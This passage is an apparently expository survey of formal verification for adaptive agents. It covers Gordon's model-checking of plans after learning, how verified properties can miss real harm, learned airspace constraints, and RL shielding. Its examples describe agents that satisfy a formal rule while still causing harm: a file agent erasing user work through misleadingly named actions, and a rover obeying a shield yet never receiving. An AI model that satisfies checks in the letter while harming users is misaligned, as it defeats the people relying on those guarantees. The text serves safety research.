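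The way Gordon prepared the plans may have affected this rate. The original plans contained no triggers, so a change could violate the property only by adding one. Any rejection based only on a missing response was therefore a false error. Plans with working triggers and responses might give a higher or lower rate.

The general incremental search produced no false errors in these experiments, but it saved little time after generalization. With 45-state plans, it averaged 2,424 seconds, compared with 2,870 for a full check of the same product, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 1% level. Restarting from the changed state avoids some of the initial search, but both methods found the same number of errors and had to run a nested search for each. An agent that fell back on this method after every rejection could lose most of the time it had saved, unless it stopped at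 the first error.

Gordon's reply to the concern about false errors is that the quick test leaves plenty of time to try other changes. An agent could test many changes until one passed, in much less time than one full check would take. This is a good answer if many changes would serve the agent equally well, as they might in evolutionary learning. It helps less if the agent needs one particular change, because the test would reject that change every time. The test would also reject every generalization that adds a trigger, even if a response always followed.

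## What a preserved property guarantees

A proof that S ⊨ P covers the action sequences in a plan. Users care about what happens on their disks or on Mars, and the proof extends to those events only if several premises hold that model checking cannot test. The plan must include everything the agents do that could affect whether the rule holds. The actions named in the plan must match real events, and the rule must exclude the harm users want to avoid. The agent must also learn by the kind of small, known changes that Gordon's proofs and fast checks cover.

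Verification can be useful even when these premises are doubtful. Gordon cites a case in which a model checker found an error in a system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The error would have released a force that worsened the vibrations. A model can reveal such an error if it is accurate about the part of the system that contains it, but guaranteeing safety requires a model that is accurate about everything that could violate the property being checked.

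### "Never delete a user's file"

Suppose that a software agent tidies a user's disk under this sample rule of Gordon's, and that its plan satisfies □ ¬delete-user-file.

The plan might include an install-update action, and the installer might empty a folder where the user has saved work. The agent never takes the delete-user-file action, so the sequence obeys the rule even though the user's work is deleted. To cover this case, the designer could split install-update into actions that show what the installer deletes, or give the installer its own plan and include it in the product plan. The same applies to any other program that uses the disk.

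The actions may also have misleading names. An agent that takes the action delete-temporary-file might follow a link into the user's documents and delete one of them. In the plan, delete-temporary-file is only a symbol, so the model checker has no information about which file is deleted. Whoever programs the action has to make sure it deletes only temporary files.

A team of agents has more ways to depart from its plan than a single agent does, because each agent relies on knowing what the others just did. Suppose that in the first step of a run F delivers, I receives and L transmits. L should then move to RECEIVING. But if L mistakes I-receive for I-deliver, it stays in TRANSMITTING while I moves to DELIVERING. The lander's harmful learning led to this same joint state, and P1 can fail on the next step even though no agent has changed its plan.

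Timing can also defeat the purpose of a preserved property. In the sample run, L transmits in step 3 and receives in step 4, when I delivers. If the transmission runs over slightly, the lander takes in new data while still sending old data. P1 was supposed to prevent this, yet the recorded sequence of actions still obeys it.

Even with a complete plan and accurate names, the file agent could overwrite a document with blanks, or encrypt it and lose the key. A designer can easily ban these actions after thinking of them, but the proof does not reveal the ones nobody thought of. The rule is also too broad, because it stops the agent from deleting a file even when the file's owner asks it to.

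Asimov's First Law is harder to translate because it also covers inaction. The closest of Gordon's properties would be a response property requiring the agent to eventually help whenever someone is in danger. But these properties refer only to the agents' actions, and being in danger is not an action. The trigger would have to be something like report-danger, so an agent that failed to notice the danger would satisfy the property. The property also sets no deadline, so an agent that helped a year late would satisfy it too. Gordon leaves open which properties best express Asimov's laws. She credits Weld and Etzioni with some initial suggestions, but thinks "much more remains to be done".

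### The limits Gordon states

The 2000 article assumes that each agent applies one learning operator at a time. Some useful changes, such as allowing an agent a new action, require several operators. Gordon does not settle whether it is better to recheck after every step, check from scratch at the end, or develop fast methods for checking whole batches.

A batch that only deletes and narrows arrows needs no check, because the proofs guarantee that each change preserves the property for the next one. In a mixed batch, an agent might add an arrow that violates the property and then delete another arrow that the violation depends on. The finished plan satisfies the property, but an agent that checks after every step would reject the addition and never reach that plan.

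Gordon also excludes stochastic plans, which include probabilities. This doesn't matter for an absolute ban on an action the agent chooses, because if no allowed sequence contains that action, it makes no difference how often the agent picks the others. But many practical rules tolerate a small risk, and deletion is then no longer safe. Suppose an agent takes one harmless action 90% of the time, another 9% of the time and a harmful action 1% of the time, under a rule that allows harm in at most 2% of cases. If learning deletes the most common action and the agent keeps the ratio between the other two, it will take the harmful one 10% of the time.

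Deadlines are another stated limit, but the proof for deletion also covers deadlines counted in steps. It applies to any rule that each sequence obeys or breaks by itself, such as "L receives within three steps of a delivery by F", so deleting or narrowing an arrow preserves that rule. A deadline in minutes is harder because the plan does not specify how long a step takes. Gordon suggests extending the work to timed automata, which keep track of time.

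When a check fails, the agent has a counterexample but no method for fixing the plan. Gordon points to 1994 work by De Raedt and Bruynooghe, which uses counterexamples to revise logical theories, and to repair methods from classical planning. She also asks whether repairing a plan takes longer than trying another learning operator and checking again. Until the agent finds an acceptable change, it can keep its old plan, which still satisfies the rule, though that may not help much if the old plan relies on a broken part. A successful check guarantees that the plan the agent adopts satisfies the rule, but not that the agent will find a plan that works.

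There is little evidence that the approach extends to other settings. Gordon tried it on a board game in which one of two competing agents evolved its strategy. The property was a check for a certain kind of cyclic behavior on the board, and the automata and operators differed slightly from those in the article. She thought the methods might extend easily to other multiagent applications, but reported no figures for the game.

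### Robots that go offline

In the 2000 article, every agent acts at every time step. The product plan therefore cannot represent a robot that stops working, unless its designers gave it an action for doing nothing. Gordon and Kiriakos Kiriakidis addressed this case using a branch of control theory in which one automaton, the supervisor, controls the actions of another.

Gordon-Spears and Kiriakidis (2004) modeled teams of land-based, airborne or submerged robots, any of which might switch offline. Their supervisor can block only controllable events, but it changes its own structure when an uncontrollable one occurs, such as a robot's failure. They use learning and verification to restore supervision and the assurance it provides. This relaxes the assumption that the original plan covers everything relevant, though the designers still have to decide in advance what counts as an event. The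 team presumably lacks that assurance between the failure and its restoration.

Gordon's later chapter "Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents" stays closer to the 2000 article. She published it under the name Spears in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective* (2006), which she edited with Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues. According to the preface by Rouff and colleagues, the chapter presents the same two approaches, safe operators and incremental rechecking.

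### Learning the rules from an expert

Gordon's methods require someone to supply the properties, but by 2007 she was working on a system that would learn them. The application was military airspace management, where planners reserve blocks of airspace for missions and have to move the ones that conflict. In *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning*, Kuter, Levine and colleagues, including Spears, explain that it is infeasible in many complex domains to get complete and correct knowledge from human experts. In others, such as space operations, there is often no expert to ask. The paper cites Gordon's 2000 article as earlier work on safe planning.

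Kuter and colleagues' simplest learner records the lowest and highest values an expert uses while solving a problem. If the expert first sets the minimum altitude of an airspace called F4 at 34,000 feet and later at 25,000, the learner reduces its lower bound to 25,000. With few examples, such bounds may be too strict, so they add a Bayesian version that assigns probabilities to the possible positions of the true limit. A user can choose a risk ε, and the system outputs a bound that is at least as safe as the true one with probability 1 − ε.

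The full system had to learn from a single demonstration. In *Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction* (Rebguns, Green and colleagues, 2009), designers supply templates, such as "a fighter has a maximum altitude", and the learner fills in the numbers. The learner assumes that the expert always chooses safe altitudes and has no preference among them. If the expert keeps placing an airspace at or below 50,000 feet, the learner gives more weight to a limit close to 50,000. Rebguns and colleagues acknowledge that real placements also depend on the mission and on other airspaces. If an expert stayed low for one of those reasons, the system would learn a limit that has little to do with safety.

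The check is different from Gordon's as well. For a minimum altitude, the system computes an expected degree of violation,

Σ P(x) · max(0, x − v),

where v is the altitude in the proposed plan and P(x) is the probability that the true minimum is x. In one example, a plan uses 34,000 feet, and there is a 12.5% chance that the minimum is 36,000. Lower possible minimums contribute nothing, so the result is 0.125 × 2,000, or 250 feet, which the system scales to 0.041 on a range from 0 to 1. It discards plan fragments that score above a threshold set by experts, so a plan can pass without satisfying every constraint. Kuter and colleagues mention the option of ignoring less severe violations if no completely safe plan turns up in time. This is a long way from S ⊨ P, which allows no exceptions.

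The airspace work partly addresses repair. Violation reports identify the constraint and the aircraft involved, and may include advice on how to fix the plan. In *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, Rebguns, Green and colleagues also assign degrees of blame to the planning programs that contributed to a violation, to help them improve.

In a test against twelve human novices, the full system scored 92% and the novices averaged 90.6%. Rebguns and colleagues also ran the system with and without its safety component, and compared the airspaces it moved with those an expert moved. Over five cases, the system and the expert agreed on 30 moves with the component and 27 without it, or 0.429 and 0.375 of all the moves that either made. When the type of move also had to match, the scores were 0.293 and 0.265. Rebguns and colleagues take these modest gains in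 similarity to the expert as a sign that the constraints steer the system away from unsafe actions, but the scores do not measure how often its plans were unsafe.

More recent theory gives another reason for caution about rules learned this way. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) proves that a learner watching an expert avoid obstacles, such as trees, will often infer a forbidden region larger than the obstacles themselves. This happens because a careful expert stays out of the whole backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which an agent can no longer avoid failure, even if it has not crashed yet. The size of this region depends on how quickly the vehicle can turn or stop, so a rule learned from a nimble aircraft may be too weak for a clumsy one.

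### Learners that change in other ways

AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, held its spring symposium series in Palo Alto, California, on March 25–27, 2002. One of the nine topics was safe learning agents. AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* contains ten papers, on subjects from driver assistance to safe learning in primates. One is titled *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*, and others deal with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In 2003 Gordon discussed progress on Asimov's laws, citing her 1998 and 2000 papers and four contributions to the symposium, which she called a workshop. She started from the distrust that commercial and military decision-makers feel toward fully autonomous agents.

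Gordon cited Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, among others. Their journal article *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), published the same year as the symposium, describes an agent that learns when to switch among several controllers. Engineers design these controllers so that any way of switching among them is safe. As with Gordon's safe operators, the proof is done in advance and the agent needs no further check. Here, though, the guarantee holds however much the agent changes its switching policy, not just for small changes. In exchange, the designers must know the physical system well enough to build suitable controllers.

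Aircraft show why that premise matters. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the top-level program of a flight control system usually consists of finite-state automata, much like Gordon's plans, but does not learn. Learning happens in the inner control loops, where it adjusts numbers. If an aileron fails, for instance, the controller may have a few seconds to learn how to fly with the surfaces that still work. It typically has dozens of parameters, and their final values can depend on their starting values. Because this learning does not change the automata's arrows, Gordon's operators do not apply. Engineers instead have to show that learning is stable and reaches a good solution fast enough.

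Another approach, called shielding in reinforcement learning, is to check the agent's actions without restricting how it learns. Designers use a model of the environment and a formal rule to build a shield, which blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Shielding is a more developed form of the run-time check that Gordon considered and set aside. The guarantee still depends on the model and the rule.

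The rovers show that a shield's protection depends on the rule it enforces. Suppose L has made its harmful change and a shield enforces P1 by blocking L-transmit whenever I is in DELIVERING. L pauses instead, so P1 holds, but I has delivered to a lander that was not receiving. L then stays in TRANSMITTING, and the same thing can happen after F's next delivery. L may never receive, which would break P2. A shield would have to enforce both properties, and for P2 it would have to check more than the next action.

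Incremental verification of neural networks is closer to Gordon's rechecking. The property usually concerns a single decision, requiring the network's output to stay within certain limits for every input in a certain range. A verifier may split the range into many smaller pieces and prove the property for each. After retraining, an incremental verifier can reuse the old division instead of searching for a new one, although it still has to check the pieces again. Retraining may alter every number in the network, but the old division is most likely to help if the network still behaves much as before. For a rule about sequences of actions, such as P2, the verifier would also need a model of how the world responds to each output, and that model would have to match real events, as Gordon's plans must.
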